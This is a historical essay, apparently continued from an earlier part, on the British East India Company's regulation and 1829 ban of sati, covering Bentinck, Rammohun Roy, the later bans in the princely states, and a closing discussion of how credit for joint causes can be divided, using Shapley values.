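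Another official's inquiry reopened the matter in 1812. This time the government decided to allow the burnings that Hinduism approved and prevent those it prohibited. By 1815 the court had told magistrates to stop a burning if the widow was under sixteen, pregnant, intoxicated, coerced or the mother of young children. The police were to find out about burnings in advance and attend them.

Applying this principle, the court asked its pandits in 1814 whether the widows of *jogis*, a caste of weavers, could be buried alive with their husbands, and whether a Brahmin widow could burn on a separate pyre. The pandits approved the burials but not the separate pyres. In 1817 the court ruled the burials unlawful too, and the government admitted that its knowledge of the relevant Hindu law had been "extremely imperfect".

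The rules had an odd legal status, as Major (2004) explains in *'Pious Flames'*, a history of Western attitudes to sati. The court drafted them as a regulation, but the governor-general would only issue them as instructions, because he feared that a regulation would look like approval. Under a law of 1799, killers could not excuse themselves by showing that the victim had asked to die. Judge Watson of the Nizamat Adalat thought this already made helping a widow burn a crime. Most of his colleagues read the law as exempting acts that religion sanctioned, though it contained no such exception.

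Even when a burning broke the rules, the courts were lenient. In 1819 relatives of a seventeen-year-old Brahmin widow helped her burn on a separate pyre after the police had repeatedly told them it was illegal. The Nizamat Adalat dropped the matter because it thought superstition had left the relatives with almost no free will.

In a much worse case, which reached the court in 1821, a fourteen-year-old Brahmin widow named Homalia climbed onto a pyre without her husband's body and jumped off when the flames reached her. Her uncles threw her back. She escaped again and ran to a river, where one of them spread out a sheet and swore by the Ganges to carry her home in it. When she sat down, he tied her up in it and threw her back on the fire. She got out once more, and a Muslim bystander killed her with a sword. Two judges wanted death sentences, while another thought the uncle deserved pity because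 an unfinished sati would have disgraced his family. The court gave the swordsman five years with labour and the uncles two years without it. It punished the Muslims more heavily because, it reasoned, they could not plead Hindu superstition.

The rules made the widow's consent the main test of a lawful burning. Sarkar argues that over a long period this indirectly and unintentionally helped people to think of women as having entitlements of their own. At the time, however, consent gave widows little protection. Major describes a widow who would have passed the Company's test, but who told the missionary Joshua Marshman that she had no relative or friend to support her and asked what else she could do.

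### Whether the rules encouraged the practice

The yearly returns, which began in 1815, give these totals for the Bengal Presidency.

| Year | Burnings | Year | Burnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 378 | 1822 | 583 |
| 1816 | 442 | 1823 | 575 |
| 1817 | 707 | 1824 | 572 |
| 1818 | 839 | 1825 | 639 |
| 1819 | 650 | 1826 | 518 |
| 1820 | 598 | 1827 | 517 |
| 1821 | 653 | 1828 | 463 |

The total for the fourteen years is 8,134 burnings, or 581 a year. Abbasi blames the government for the early rise. In her view, it revived a custom that had died out in many areas, then took credit for abolishing what it had written into law. She says that burnings "nearly tripled" between 1815 and 1818, but they rose from 378 to 839, a factor of 2.2.

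Many of the Company's own servants also thought the rules had backfired. A police officer who attended a burning and let it continue seemed to give it the government's approval. Another judge of the Nizamat Adalat complained in 1821 that Hindus no longer knew what the government allowed and forbade. By 1829 Bentinck could call it "the very general opinion" that interference had done more harm than good.

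The returns cannot prove this, because they start two years after the first instructions went out and there is no official figure from before the rules to compare them with. The missionary William Carey collected reports of 438 burnings within thirty miles of Calcutta in 1803, more than officials recorded for the entire presidency in 1815. His figure may be too high, as it relied on what people told his assistants, but it suggests that the first returns missed many deaths and that part of the later rise came from better reporting. In September 1817 the government began requiring relatives to notify the police before a burning, which would have brought more cases to light in 1818, the peak year.

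The other explanation is the great cholera epidemic that began in Bengal in 1817, since more dead husbands meant more widows. Cholera probably accounts for some of the increase, but hardly all of it. Burnings rose by a factor of 1.9 between 1816 and 1818. For cholera to explain the whole rise, deaths among married Hindu men would have had to almost double in the places where sati was common. An official calculation that Yang cites put the normal death rate at one person in 33 each year. Burnings also stayed far above their 1815 level for the next decade. Bentinck mentions cholera only to explain an increase in 1824 and 1825, and the returns show an increase only in 1825.

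Better reporting and cholera could together explain most of the rise, and the officials who blamed the rules could not separate these causes from the effect of the government's apparent approval. The evidence that official disapproval could reduce the numbers is stronger. Jessore district had 30 burnings in 1824, 16 in 1825, three in 1826 and none in the next two years. Bentinck credits this to a magistrate named Pigou, who exceeded his legal powers. Some families may have hidden burnings from him, but the contrast with the rest of Bengal is large, and nobody seems to have protested publicly.

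The returns were unreliable but politically important. Parliament published the first collection of official papers on sati in 1821, and campaigners in Britain quoted from them. Beckett (2019), in *Spiritual arithmetic*, calls the episode an "information panic". The detailed entries also contradicted many readers' image of the victim as a young, high-caste bride. Of the 839 widows in 1818, Yang counts 123 aged seventy or over and only 98 aged twenty-five or under. Lugnee, a widow in Bihar, burned at ninety, twenty-five years after her husband's death. In 1823 Brahmins made up 41 per cent of the widows and Sudras, the lowest of the four classes of Hindu society, 51 per cent. Even in Hughli, one of the worst districts, Yang estimates that about 0.7 per cent of new widows burned in 1822.

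### The case for leaving it alone

The Company held India with an army made up mostly of Indians, and some officials opposed a ban because they feared how these soldiers would react. Lord Hastings, governor-general until 1823, wrote that the Bengal Army took no men of low caste and that its soldiers would see sati as a matter of faith and family honour. He believed he could have won their consent, but only because of his personal influence with them.

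Others thought a ban would be wrong as well as dangerous. The magistrate of Dacca argued in 1818 that the government had always promised not to interfere with religion, and that if it broke this promise, Hindus would be right to distrust every later law. Major rightly takes this sort of objection seriously. Religious toleration was also being debated in Britain, where Parliament removed most of the remaining legal restrictions on Protestant dissenters in 1828 and on Catholics in 1829. Many of the missionaries who campaigned against sati were dissenters and had good reason to defend religious freedom, even for a religion they despised.

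Campaigners for abolition mostly accepted the principle and argued about its limits. John Poynder, an English campaigner, quoted the philosopher John Locke, who had written that a magistrate need not tolerate the sacrifice of infants just because it happened at a religious meeting. On this view, the state could punish any act in a temple that it would punish elsewhere, whatever the Hindu scriptures said about sati.

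They also pointed out that the Company interfered with Hindu customs when it wanted to. It had outlawed the killing of infant daughters and taxed pilgrims who came to bathe in the Ganges. In 1817 it had made Brahmins liable to the death penalty, although Hindu law explicitly forbade killing them. Defenders of toleration answered that scripture supported sati but not infanticide. They had more trouble explaining the death penalty for Brahmins, which the government had introduced without serious consequences.

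The Company's earlier rulings were a further obstacle to a ban. Judge Leycester of the Nizamat Adalat wrote in 1821 that the government could not consistently call something murder today when it had called it justifiable the day before. Regulation was meant as a cautious step towards abolition, but it had committed the government to the claim that most burnings were lawful, and every burning that a policeman watched and allowed made a ban harder to argue for.

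### Bentinck asks the army

Bentinck had a personal reason to be careful when he became governor-general in July 1828. He had been governor of Madras in 1806, when Indian soldiers at Vellore mutinied over what they saw as an attack on their religious customs, and the Company had recalled him. In November 1828, according to *Bentinck: Humanitarian and Imperialist* (1965), his military secretary, Captain Benson, sent a confidential circular to forty-nine army officers chosen as the best judges of how Indian soldiers would react.

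Bentinck's full minute of 8 November 1829, *Rationale for banning Sati 1829*, sorts their answers into four groups.

| Opinion | Officers |
|---|---|
| Against any interference | 5 |
| For abolition, but against a direct ban by the government | 12 |
| For abolition through indirect pressure by magistrates and other officials | 8 |
| For an immediate and public ban | 24 |

Bentinck found the army poll satisfactory. Forty-four of the 49 officers wanted the practice to end, and few of those who opposed a public ban expected immediate trouble. But only 24, one short of a majority, supported the direct ban he was about to impose. On the day of the ban, his government told the Company's directors in London that "a few" of the officials consulted had preferred indirect methods. In the army poll, eight officers had preferred them, or 20 counting everyone who wanted abolition without a direct ban.

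The judges were more united. In their report for 1828, four of the five on the Nizamat Adalat recommended immediate abolition and the fifth hesitated. By the following year all five were in favour. Both superintendents of police agreed. Bentinck also says that nine-tenths of the officials in the districts supported abolition, though he admits he has no documents to show it.

He was equally interested in whether anyone could resist a ban. In the provinces around Calcutta, where most burnings took place, he thought rebellion impossible because the people lacked courage and had submitted to rulers for centuries. Few of them served in the army. The rich landowners of Bengal owed their position to British rule, and he believed they would keep their dependants quiet. He was less sure of the "bold and manly" people further up the Ganges, but they burned so few widows that he did not expect them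 to fight for the custom.

Bentinck's remark that Britain was now supreme was part of this calculation. Since Hastings had left India, the Company had defeated the kingdom of Ava in Burma and taken Bhartpur, a fortress reputed to be impregnable. Bentinck said he would have acted as his predecessors did in their circumstances. He claimed only to be in a safer position to stop sati, not to see the wrong more clearly than they had. The claim is modest and probably fair, but it also means that sati continued for decades under men who thought it an outrage.

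In his minute, Bentinck considers whether Hindu society might have ended sati by itself. Burnings had fallen by 54 between 1827 and 1828. He writes that if education had caused the fall, it would be unwise to disturb this "sure though slow process of self-correction", but he decides that it had not. He thinks opinion had changed among the upper ranks in Calcutta but not among the population at large, and that the fall was more likely due to a healthier year or to pressure from European officials. He offers no evidence about popular opinion. His predecessor, Lord Amherst, had looked at much the same trend and predicted that sati would not last long as learning spread.

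Near the end, Bentinck explains his motives, putting the benefit of the Hindus first. He hopes that once they have given up this custom they will abandon others and stop being "the slaves of every foreign conqueror". He mentions his wish for his government to have the credit only after this, "descending from these higher considerations". There is no reason to think he was insincere about the first motive, but he did care who got the credit. Major reports that the London Missionary Society warned its publications not to print letters thanking him, because he would not want the public to think missionaries had guided him.

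### Roy's advice and why Bentinck rejected it

Before the ban, Roy told Bentinck that he preferred quiet obstruction by the police to a public law. He warned that Hindus would notice that the English had promised toleration while fighting for power and broken the promise once they had won, and would expect forced conversion next.

Roy's advice comes to us from Bentinck, who was explaining why he did not follow it. Still, nothing suggests that Bentinck invented the advice, and he had no obvious reason to, since it weakened his case. Mitta, in *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation*, says that Roy's biographer Amiya Sen accepts this account and puts Roy on the side of "restraint and caution". The University of Nottingham says that Roy supported the ban and advised educating people more widely about sati. That describes his public position after December 1829 better than what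 he told Bentinck beforehand.

Eight of the army officers gave almost the same advice as Roy, and experience in Jessore seemed to show that it could work. Bentinck conceded that quiet pressure would be just as effective as a law, would cause less alarm and would be easier to abandon if it failed.

He had two main objections. The first was that his government was "bound by Parliament to rule by law and not by their good pleasure". When Pigou moved from Jessore to Cuttack and tried the same methods there, his superiors stopped him because he was breaking the law. His second objection was that secrecy did not suit a government with nothing to fear. The letter to the directors adds that an unwritten policy would leave each local officer to decide for himself in a very delicate matter.

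The legal objection seems stronger. Unofficial obstruction depends on the magistrate. An energetic one might end the burnings in his district, but his successor could let them start again, and a widow would have no law to appeal to. Roy was surely right, though, that a ban would make many Hindus suspicious. Bentinck agreed that it would cause extensive dissatisfaction but expected this to pass.

### Why the regulation quotes scripture

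The minute and the regulation that followed it 26 days later treat Hinduism differently. Horace Wilson, a leading Sanskrit scholar who opposed the ban, had told Bentinck that it was a dangerous evasion to try to prove that sati was not essentially part of the Hindu religion. Bentinck wrote in the minute that he entirely agreed. He thought the question was "not what the rite is but what it is supposed to be", and he had no doubt that nearly all Hindus sincerely regarded it as sacred.

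The preamble to Regulation XVII of 4 December 1829, printed in India of the Past's *Sati Ban Regulation December 1829*, states that sati is "nowhere enjoined by the religion of the Hindus as an imperative duty". It adds that in Hinduism a life of purity is preferable for the widow, that most Hindus did not practise sati, and that some burnings had involved atrocities that Hindus themselves considered unlawful.

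Bentinck did not strictly contradict himself, because a rite can be sacred without being compulsory, as a pilgrimage often is. But the preamble uses this distinction to suggest that a ban would leave Hinduism more or less intact, which is close to the evasion he and Wilson had rejected. It also closely resembles the case Roy had made from scripture.

Major points out that the government had found no new scriptural evidence. The scholar Henry Colebrooke had reported in 1794 that the texts approved of sati but did not require it. He thought they preferred it to ascetic widowhood, though the preamble ranked ascetic widowhood higher. Officials had for years treated the texts' approval as a reason to tolerate the rite, but now treated the absence of a command as a reason to ban it. Major concludes that the British acted when they did mainly because it had become safe. Most of the minute is about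 safety and very little is about scripture, which supports her conclusion.

The regulation required landowners, their agents and village headmen to report any planned burning to the police or face a fine of up to 200 rupees. The police were to warn the crowd and, if it persisted, use all lawful means to stop the burning. Anyone who helped was guilty of culpable homicide, "whether the sacrifice be voluntary on her part or not", and could not plead that the widow had asked for help. This finally made Watson's reading of the old murder law the official one. The Nizamat Adalat could impose the death penalty on those who used force or burned a widow who was drugged or drunk.

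Bentinck's draft had been milder. It told the police to warn people but not to prevent a burning by force, because he feared fights at the pyre. The judges thought this restriction unnecessary and persuaded him to leave the police more freedom. He still sent separate instructions asking them to use their powers with moderation.

Mitta calls the ban perhaps the only social law in 190 years of colonial rule that made no concession to orthodox opinion. That is true of the penalties, but the preamble makes a small concession by defending the ban partly in Hindu terms. In 1830 the government extended the substance of the law to the rest of British India. The governor of Bombay accepted it reluctantly because he had been working with leading Indians towards the same end and preferred to continue.

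### Petitions in Calcutta and London

Despite his earlier warning, Roy supported the law once Bentinck had passed it. He presented the governor-general with an address from about 300 prominent Hindus, thanking him for rescuing them from "the gross stigma hitherto attached to our character as wilful murderers of females". Roy had always shared Bentinck's aim and disagreed only about the method. An open attack on the law by its best-known Hindu sympathiser would also have helped its opponents.

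The orthodox party brought Bentinck its own petition on 14 January 1830. Radhakanta Deb founded the Dharma Sabha, or Dharma Society, that month to campaign for repeal. The petition, which World History Commons reprints, describes the ban as one Bentinck is about to pass, so the party may have drafted it before December 1829.

The ban's Hindu opponents have a stronger religious case than its reputation suggests. They argue that Hinduism rests on usage as well as written precept, and that very old usage is as sacred as any text. If so, it matters little that no verse commands a widow to burn. They describe sati as "not merely a sacred duty but a high privilege", which widows choose for the sake of their husbands' souls and their own. They also complain that Bentinck has taken advice from Hindus who have abandoned their ancestors' religion and eat forbidden food with Europeans, when only pandits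 and Brahmins of holy life should interpret the sacred books.

The argument from usage is a good reply to the preamble, and Bentinck had privately accepted its main premise when he agreed that what counted was what Hindus believed. But it does not address his other reason, that a government should not permit this kind of death whatever people believed about it. To that, the petitioners replied that widows burned of their own accord, which was hard to maintain after fifteen years of official reports about ropes, drugs and children.

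Opponents of the ban argued that Acts of Parliament protected Hindu laws and customs. This legal claim was stronger than their historical claim that no Muslim government had ever interfered with sati. The Mughals had required permission for it and had sometimes prevented it.

Bentinck refused to withdraw the regulation and told the petitioners that they could appeal to the king in council. They hired an English lawyer, Francis Bathie, to take their case to London. His ship sprang a leak soon after leaving and had to run ashore. Bathie wrote to the petitioners that God had saved everyone on board because the ship was carrying their petition. Roy's old newspaper credited the accident to the virtue of Indian women.

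Roy was in England by 1831. He and his allies had heard that the orthodox petition would go to the House of Lords, so he brought a counter-petition addressed to the Lords and took it to the Marquess of Lansdowne. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lansdowne presented it on 1 July 1831. Its signatories said they had consulted the scriptures and found no authority for sati. They repeated Roy's argument from Manu and added that certain Hindu princes had introduced the burnings for private reasons. Lansdowne praised the ban but said the Privy Council, which was to hear the appeal, had a duty to listen to the other side if that side wished to be heard.

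The Privy Council rejected the appeal in 1832. It called sati "a flagrant offence against society", according to the BBC's *How the fight to ban burning of widows in India was won*. This wording is closer to Poynder's and Locke's arguments than to the preamble's, since an act can be an offence against society whatever scripture says.

### The softer law of 1862

The strict version of the ban lasted just over thirty years. Macaulay, who had praised Bentinck in 1835 for abolishing cruel rites, began to undo part of that work in his 1837 draft of a criminal code for India. He proposed leniency for people who could show that they had lit the pyre at the widow's request. He noted that a woman who burned herself might be acting from a "strong sense of religious duty" or of honour.

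The government left the draft alone for two decades and returned to it after the rebellion of 1857. Indian soldiers had risen against the Company over reports that their new cartridges were greased with animal fat, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. Mitta, whom the BBC interviewed, believes that the British then softened the law on sati to appease high-caste Hindus. These Hindus resented the 1829 ban, an 1850 law that let outcasts and converts inherit family property, and an 1856 law that let widows remarry.

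From 1862, helping a widow burn was no longer culpable homicide, and the special death penalty disappeared. A defendant could claim that the widow had consented, in which case the crime was abetting a suicide. This brought back the distinction between willing and unwilling widows that Bentinck had tried to remove, although helping even a willing widow remained illegal, unlike under the rules of 1812 to 1817.

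Roy's warning seems better founded now than it did in 1830, since the soldiers who rebelled in 1857 feared something very like the forced conversion he had mentioned. Some British writers later named the abolition of sati as a cause of the rebellion, but the ban was 28 years old by then and can only have been one grievance among several. Bentinck was right that the ban itself would not set off a revolt.

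Courts were still hearing sati cases in the twentieth century. In 1913 the lawyer Motilal Nehru defended six high-caste men who said that a widow's piety had miraculously set her pyre alight. The judges rejected this and convicted them of abetting suicide. In 1987, after a teenage widow burned in Rajasthan, the government of Nehru's great-grandson Rajiv Gandhi brought back the death penalty for abetting a sati. The preamble to the new law borrowed from Bentinck's regulation.

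## Whether the ban needed Roy and whether the end of widow burning needed the ban

Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about who ended sati, partly because the legal ban and the decline of the practice were separate changes. The Company made widow burning a crime in 1829, and Hindu families largely gave it up over the following decades. The law might have come without Roy even if the change in behaviour depended on people like him.

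### Who gets the credit

The claim that Bentinck ended sati is better supported than its reputation suggests. Nobody else in Bengal could make burning a widow a crime, and the Company's government had declined to do so for decades. The National Archives' *Suttee*, a catalogue entry for the Company's papers, lists a refusal as late as December 1824. Bentinck passed the law within seventeen months of taking office, despite his experience at Vellore. *The world of sati* (Datta, 2006) gives him sole credit. Three weeks before the ban, Sir Charles Metcalfe, a member of the governor-general's council, predicted that Indians would one day call it the best act of the British government, and Datta endorses that prediction. Datta also stresses Bentinck's closeness to Bentham. Before leaving for India, Bentinck had assured Bentham that Bentham would be the real governor-general.

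Other admirers of the ban had more to gain from it. Blunn (2024) reports in *Sati and its abolition in British social and political discourses c. 1832-1895* that The Times brought it up hundreds of times to defend British rule. That does not make the story false, but "sole" credit is hard to defend because Bentinck's predecessors had also thought sati an outrage, and Bentinck said that in their circumstances he would have acted as they did.

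The historian Jörg Fisch, who wrote a world history of widow burning, thinks the ban would have come with or without Bentinck. According to Datta, who disagrees, Fisch argues that British civil and military officers wanted a ban so badly that no governor-general could have held out against them. There is good evidence of this pressure. Abbasi, drawing on Fisch, notes that officials in the worst districts of Bengal asked for a prohibition between 1816 and 1818 and expected no unrest. Hansard records a speaker telling the House of Commons in 1825 that some of the most active magistrates and judges thought the government had only to express its will. Bentinck told his council that the government would be "following, not preceding, the tide of public opinion", but he was trying to win their consent and had good reason to make the step look small.

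(Abbasi calls Fisch an imperial historian and quotes him on the "untainted" humanitarian achievement of 1829. Given the argument Datta attributes to him, he was probably describing the view he meant to attack.)

Officials had been asking for a ban for thirteen years by then, though, and two governors-general had refused. Fisch needs to explain why the third could not. By 1829 the judges were unanimous and the Company no longer had a dangerous neighbour, so perhaps any governor-general would soon have given way. "Inevitable" seems too strong for a ban in 1829 but about right for one in the 1830s.

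In the Worldcrunch version of her essay, Sarkar writes that the legal abolition "came from" Roy, and that Indian reformers, not colonial modernisation, changed the treatment of women. Her best argument is that the government was so unwilling to interfere with religion that it needed a scriptural case for the ban, which Roy supplied.

But the government already had most of this case from Colebrooke and its own pandits, and Bentinck privately thought the scriptural question was irrelevant. Roy stated the argument most fully and made it public. Sarkar is more convincing about the wider change, because no regulation could have changed how Bengalis thought about widows' abilities or their lives at home.

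Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the credit matters less than what the participants were arguing about. Officials, missionaries and Bengali gentlemen on both sides disputed what Hindu tradition really was and how far the state could intrude on it. The women who burned were marginal to the debate. Mani also thinks the government's decision in 1829 reflected a new estimate of its own power more than humanitarian impulse. Bentinck's preoccupation with safety in his minute supports this.

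Mani's most valuable evidence comes from the pyres, where the widows' surviving words concern hardship and what people expected of a widow, and hardly ever scripture. According to Rachel Dwyer's review in Times Higher Education, Mani finds that widows mostly burned because they had no emotional or financial support, or because someone had tied them up or drugged them. A story that Major takes from a missionary paper supports this. A man died leaving two young widows, both determined to burn. One did, but the other was pregnant and had to wait until a month after the birth. She spent that time with her own parents, who made her so welcome that when her in-laws came to complete the sati she refused to consider it. The missionaries chose the story because it suited their argument, but it is plausible. If many widows were in her position, a decent home would have saved more of them than a correct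 reading of Manu. Roy saw this too, in his pages on property and married life, the part of his case that the government used least.

Major, in *Sati and the Civilising Mission*, accepts much of Mani's criticism but thinks that leaving out humanitarian motives is almost as bad as taking them at face value. In the seventeenth century, Europeans were as likely to praise a widow for her courage and piety as to call sati barbarous. John Zephaniah Holwell, an eighteenth-century Company official, asked his readers to look at the women without prejudice and admit that they acted on heroic and rational principles. By the early nineteenth century almost every British writer was hostile to it, and Major connects this with new ideas in Britain about suicide, motherhood and the rights of individuals. The Company also felt a growing need to justify its rule in moral terms, so political and moral aims were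 always mixed.

Major's account explains the timing better than its rivals do. British officials had wanted to stop sati for years but had not acted because they thought a ban would be dangerous. Safety alone would have given them no reason to ban it. They needed both the desire to end sati and the belief that a ban was safe, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

### Bengal without Roy

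Even if Roy had never written about sati, the Company would probably have banned it not much later than it did. Most of the judges and officials whose opinions Bentinck collected already favoured abolition. The only private advice that Roy, his most famous Indian ally, is known to have given him was not to pass a public law. If Bentinck had followed that advice, there would have been no regulation in 1829.

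In some places British officials had already stopped the burnings without help from a Hindu campaign. Bentinck mentions that none had taken place in Calcutta, within the limits of the Supreme Court's jurisdiction, since the time of Sir John Anstruther, chief justice until 1806. Metcalfe never allowed one in the Delhi territory when he governed it. But in 1821, according to Hansard, a member of the House of Commons pointed out that families in Calcutta and Madras got around these local prohibitions by taking the widow outside the boundary. The natural next step was a rule for the whole province, which officials could work out for themselves.

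Roy may have made the ban easier to defend. He is the only Indian reformer whom Bentinck names in the minute, and the address of thanks from 300 Hindus let the government say that it had not acted against the wishes of all its subjects. In London, his counter-petition made it harder for the orthodox party to claim to speak for all Hindus. But the Privy Council rejected the party's appeal because it regarded sati as an offence against society, a reason that did not depend on how many Hindus agreed.

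Without Roy, other Hindus would still have objected to the custom. Mrityunjay Vidyalankar would still have given his opinion, and some of the 300 would still have held theirs. Bentinck relied on disagreement among Hindus. He passed on a report that the Peshwa, the last ruler of the Maratha state in western India, had not allowed the rite, and that the southern kingdom of Tanjore prohibited it too. He admitted he had not asked what the report was based on, but he thought that if it was true, Hindus could not be unanimous about their religious duty. If every Hindu in Bengal had revered sati, his officials would have been less confident and more worried about the army. The ban may well have needed some local dissent, but it is much less likely to have needed Roy in particular.

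### Bengal without the ban

It is harder to say what would have happened without the regulation, partly because the answer depends on what the British would have done instead. If Fisch is right, they would have passed a similar law a few years later. If they had taken Roy's advice, the police would have obstructed burnings everywhere, as Pigou did in Jessore, and the numbers would have fallen without a public law. The more interesting possibility is that the government would have kept its old rules and left the rest to Hindu society.

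Lord Amherst, Bentinck's predecessor, wrote in a minute of March 1827, which Mitta quotes, that he was not prepared to recommend a complete ban. He preferred to trust to the spread of knowledge among Indians "for the gradual suppression of this detestable superstition", and he could not believe that the burning of widows would long survive it. He knew that this position might make him look insensitive. The member of parliament who spoke in 1821 had put his hopes in the same process. Horace Wilson, the Sanskrit scholar, warned that a ban would do harm, because if Hindus came to suspect the government's intentions, they would turn away from the European education that he thought was starting to teach them a purer morality.

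Bentinck saw no change of opinion outside the upper ranks in Calcutta. The official returns can support either him or Amherst, depending on the starting year. Recorded burnings fell from 639 in 1825 to 463 in 1828, or about 10 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been fewer than fifty a year by about 1849, and roughly 3,600 more widows would have died by then. But 1825 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 1821, the fall is a little under 5 per cent a year. At that rate burnings would not have dropped below fifty a year until the 1870s, and more than 8,000 widows would have died by then. Neither projection is very reliable, because nobody knows how much of the fall came from changing opinions and how much from better health or tougher policing. They do suggest that Amherst could have been right that the practice was declining and still have been recommending a terrible policy.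 The ban saved fewer people than these totals because some families evaded it. Nobody can say how many did, since the government stopped collecting figures after 1829.

Education was also a less reliable way to end sati than Amherst supposed. Dwyer describes the *bhadralok*, the Bengali gentry, as the class that campaigned against sati, but also as the one in which most of the burnings took place. Bengali newspapers mentioned the burning of a man's widow as an ordinary detail in his obituary. The *bhadralok* were among the best-educated people in the province, though their education was mostly not the Western kind that Amherst had in mind. Radhakanta Deb had a good deal of Western education, and he led the campaign to keep the rite legal.

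Reverence for sati has outlasted both the ban and a great deal of schooling, and it remained common long after burnings had become very rare. Roop Kanwar, the eighteen-year-old widow whose death led to the law of 1987, burned at Deorala in Rajasthan. Major writes that a quarter of a million people or more came to pay their respects in the following days, although the government had forbidden them to glorify her. Rajasthan differs from Bengal, and its princes came under the ban late, but the crowds still make it hard to believe that admiration for the rite would have died out quickly by itself.

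### The kingdoms that banned it later

Bentinck's regulation did not apply to the princely states, the Indian kingdoms that kept their own rulers under British supremacy. These states covered about a third of India's land and held about a fifth of its people. The Company managed their foreign relations but had mostly promised by treaty not to interfere in their internal affairs. In 1830 many of them tolerated sati and some revered it. By 1860 all of them had banned it, at least on paper. They seem at first to offer a good comparison, since they were a large group of societies that practised widow burning but were not subject to Bentinck's law.

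The Company never left the princely states entirely alone, however. In 1834 it pressed the ruler of Gwalior to outlaw sati. He agreed to do so in the villages scattered among British ones but refused elsewhere. Two burnings followed in quick succession. The British Resident, the Company's representative at his court, feared that interference had encouraged the burnings, and for the next ten years the Bengal government mostly avoided the subject. The Bombay government kept trying to persuade the rulers in its own region. In February 1835 one of its agents tried to stop the burning of at least five women at the funeral of the raja of Ahmednuggar. Armed men wounded a British officer, the troops withdrew, and the women burned in the middle of the night. The agent reported that they went screaming, while the raja's heir insisted that he had tried to dissuade them and they had refused.

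The Company adopted a clear policy of pressing the princes to abolish sati only in 1845, according to Reviews in History's *Sovereignty and Social Reform in India*, which discusses Major's later book on the subject. Its methods then became steadily less polite. In 1847 Lord Hardinge, the governor-general, began publishing a list of the rulers who had complied. He made abolition a term of the Company's agreement with the maharaja of Patiala, who had asked to promise it in a separate letter instead. In 1852 the agent at Jodhpur refused to attend the court's Dussera festival until the maharaja issued a ban, which he did. The raja of Bikaner told his subjects in 1855 that sati must stop because the British considered it a crime and it was "right and proper to do what that Government desires".

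The timing suggests that this pressure made a difference. While the Bengal government kept quiet, the great Rajput kingdoms of the north-west did very little about sati. In December 1847 the British agent in Rajputana wrote that the past two years had brought more progress than the greatest optimist could have expected a few years earlier, and by 1854 only three states in India still had no ban. Opinion in these kingdoms may have been turning against sati on its own, but their rulers did not legislate until the British insisted.

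Jaipur is the best case for the opposite view. A council of regency governed for its child ruler and banned sati there on 23 August 1846. John Ludlow, the British agent, sat on the council and had worked towards the ban for years. He asked the leading nobles what they thought of sati, collected written condemnations from several, and sent copies to his fellow agents to show to other rulers. His superior reprimanded him for breaking the policy of silence, but the Company's directors in London then decided to allow their agents more freedom.

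Major nevertheless thinks that the Jaipur council acted largely from conviction. Local pandits had found no sanction for the rite in the texts, and the council published a statement saying so with its order. Neighbouring Jodhpur had not yet banned sati, and the nobles also complained that their daughters, who married into its ruling clan, might still burn, while Jodhpur's daughters were safe in Jaipur. Men who were only trying to please the British would have had no reason to bring this up. Our source for the complaint is a British official, and sati was already fairly rare in Jaipur, which must have made it easier to give up. But the council's reasons seem to have been partly its own. The ruler of Bundi, another Rajput state, wrote to Ludlow that he had delayed his own ban until he had studied the scriptures.

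The British public gave Ludlow all the credit. A popular newspaper told the story under the heading "What One Man Can Do", and a pamphlet of 1855 called the reform the work of a single British officer. Ludlow was persistent and clever, but he worked by finding Indians who already disapproved of sati and getting others to listen to them.

The princely states are an imperfect guide to what Bengal would have done without a ban. Their rulers all knew what the Company wanted, and many owed it their thrones. The ban in neighbouring British territory also affected them. In 1834 a dying man from Bombay travelled to nearby Colaba so that his wife could burn there legally. In 1842 a widow about to burn near the British camp at Hyderabad talked to some officers, tore the flowers from her hair and walked across the river into Company territory. Without the ban, the man would have had less reason to leave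 home, and the widow would not have had that refuge.

The custom also differed between the regions. In Rajputana it belonged mainly to royal and noble families, who took pride in it as part of a warrior tradition, whereas in Bengal widows of all classes burned. Nobody counted burnings in the princely states as the Company's police had in Bengal, so historians can date the laws there but not the decline in burnings. A law could have very little effect, as in Hyderabad, where the ruler issued his second prohibition in 1850 and did almost nothing to enforce it. Six widows burned there in a single year, more than anyone had reported before.

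### Joint causes

The raja of Churcarie, a small state in central India, told the British that he had long wanted to abolish sati but that some of his people would not agree. The Company's request gave him the leverage he needed, and it worked quickly because he already supported a ban. Other rulers needed the same help but were less open about it. The Rao of Serohi consented to a ban, then asked the British agent to send out the order so that his nobles would blame the Company.

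Causes like these are joint causes, which together produce much more than the sum of what each would produce alone. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) why nobody can divide up their effect. If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, one can measure each man's share by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each built.

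The invented figures in this table illustrate what goes wrong. They give the chance that a cruel custom ends within a generation, depending on whether the society has reformers and whether it has a ruler willing to act. The two are joint causes in the middle column, while their effects simply add up in the right-hand column.

| Present in the society | Joint causes (invented) | Separate causes (invented) |
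|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Reformers alone | 20% | 42.5% |
| Willing ruler alone | 30% | 52.5% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

In the case of joint causes, the chance is 90 per cent when both the reformers and the ruler are present. Without the reformers it drops to 30, a loss of 60 points, and without the ruler it drops to 20, a loss of 70. Someone who used these losses to measure credit would assign 130 points, although the two causes together raised the chance by only 85, from 5 per cent to 90. The admirers of Bentinck and the admirers of Roy can therefore both be right that their man's side was indispensable, but they are wrong if they conclude that the other side contributed little.

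A standard way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method is to add the causes one at a time, note how much each raises the chance, and average over all the possible orders. If the reformers come first, they raise the chance from 5 to 20 per cent, which is 15 points. If they come second, they raise it from 30 to 90 per cent, which is 60 points. Their Shapley value is the average, 37.5 points. The ruler adds 25 points when first and 70 when second, an average of 47.5. The two values sum to 85 points, the full rise from 5 to 90 per cent.

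This is a reasonable way to share out credit. It gives each cause the points it achieves alone, 15 for the reformers and 25 for the ruler, and splits the remaining 45 equally because neither could have produced them without the other. But the equal split is a rule of fairness, and it doesn't show what would happen if one cause were missing. Subtracting the ruler's 47.5 points from 90 leaves 42.5, well above the chance of 20 in the table for a society that has only reformers.

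The right-hand column shows that a more sophisticated subtraction would not help. The Shapley values there are also 37.5 for the reformers and 47.5 for the ruler, but removing the ruler lowers the chance only to 42.5 per cent, more than twice as high as in the other society. A historian who knew the exact shares of credit in both societies would still not know which had the better chance without its ruler.

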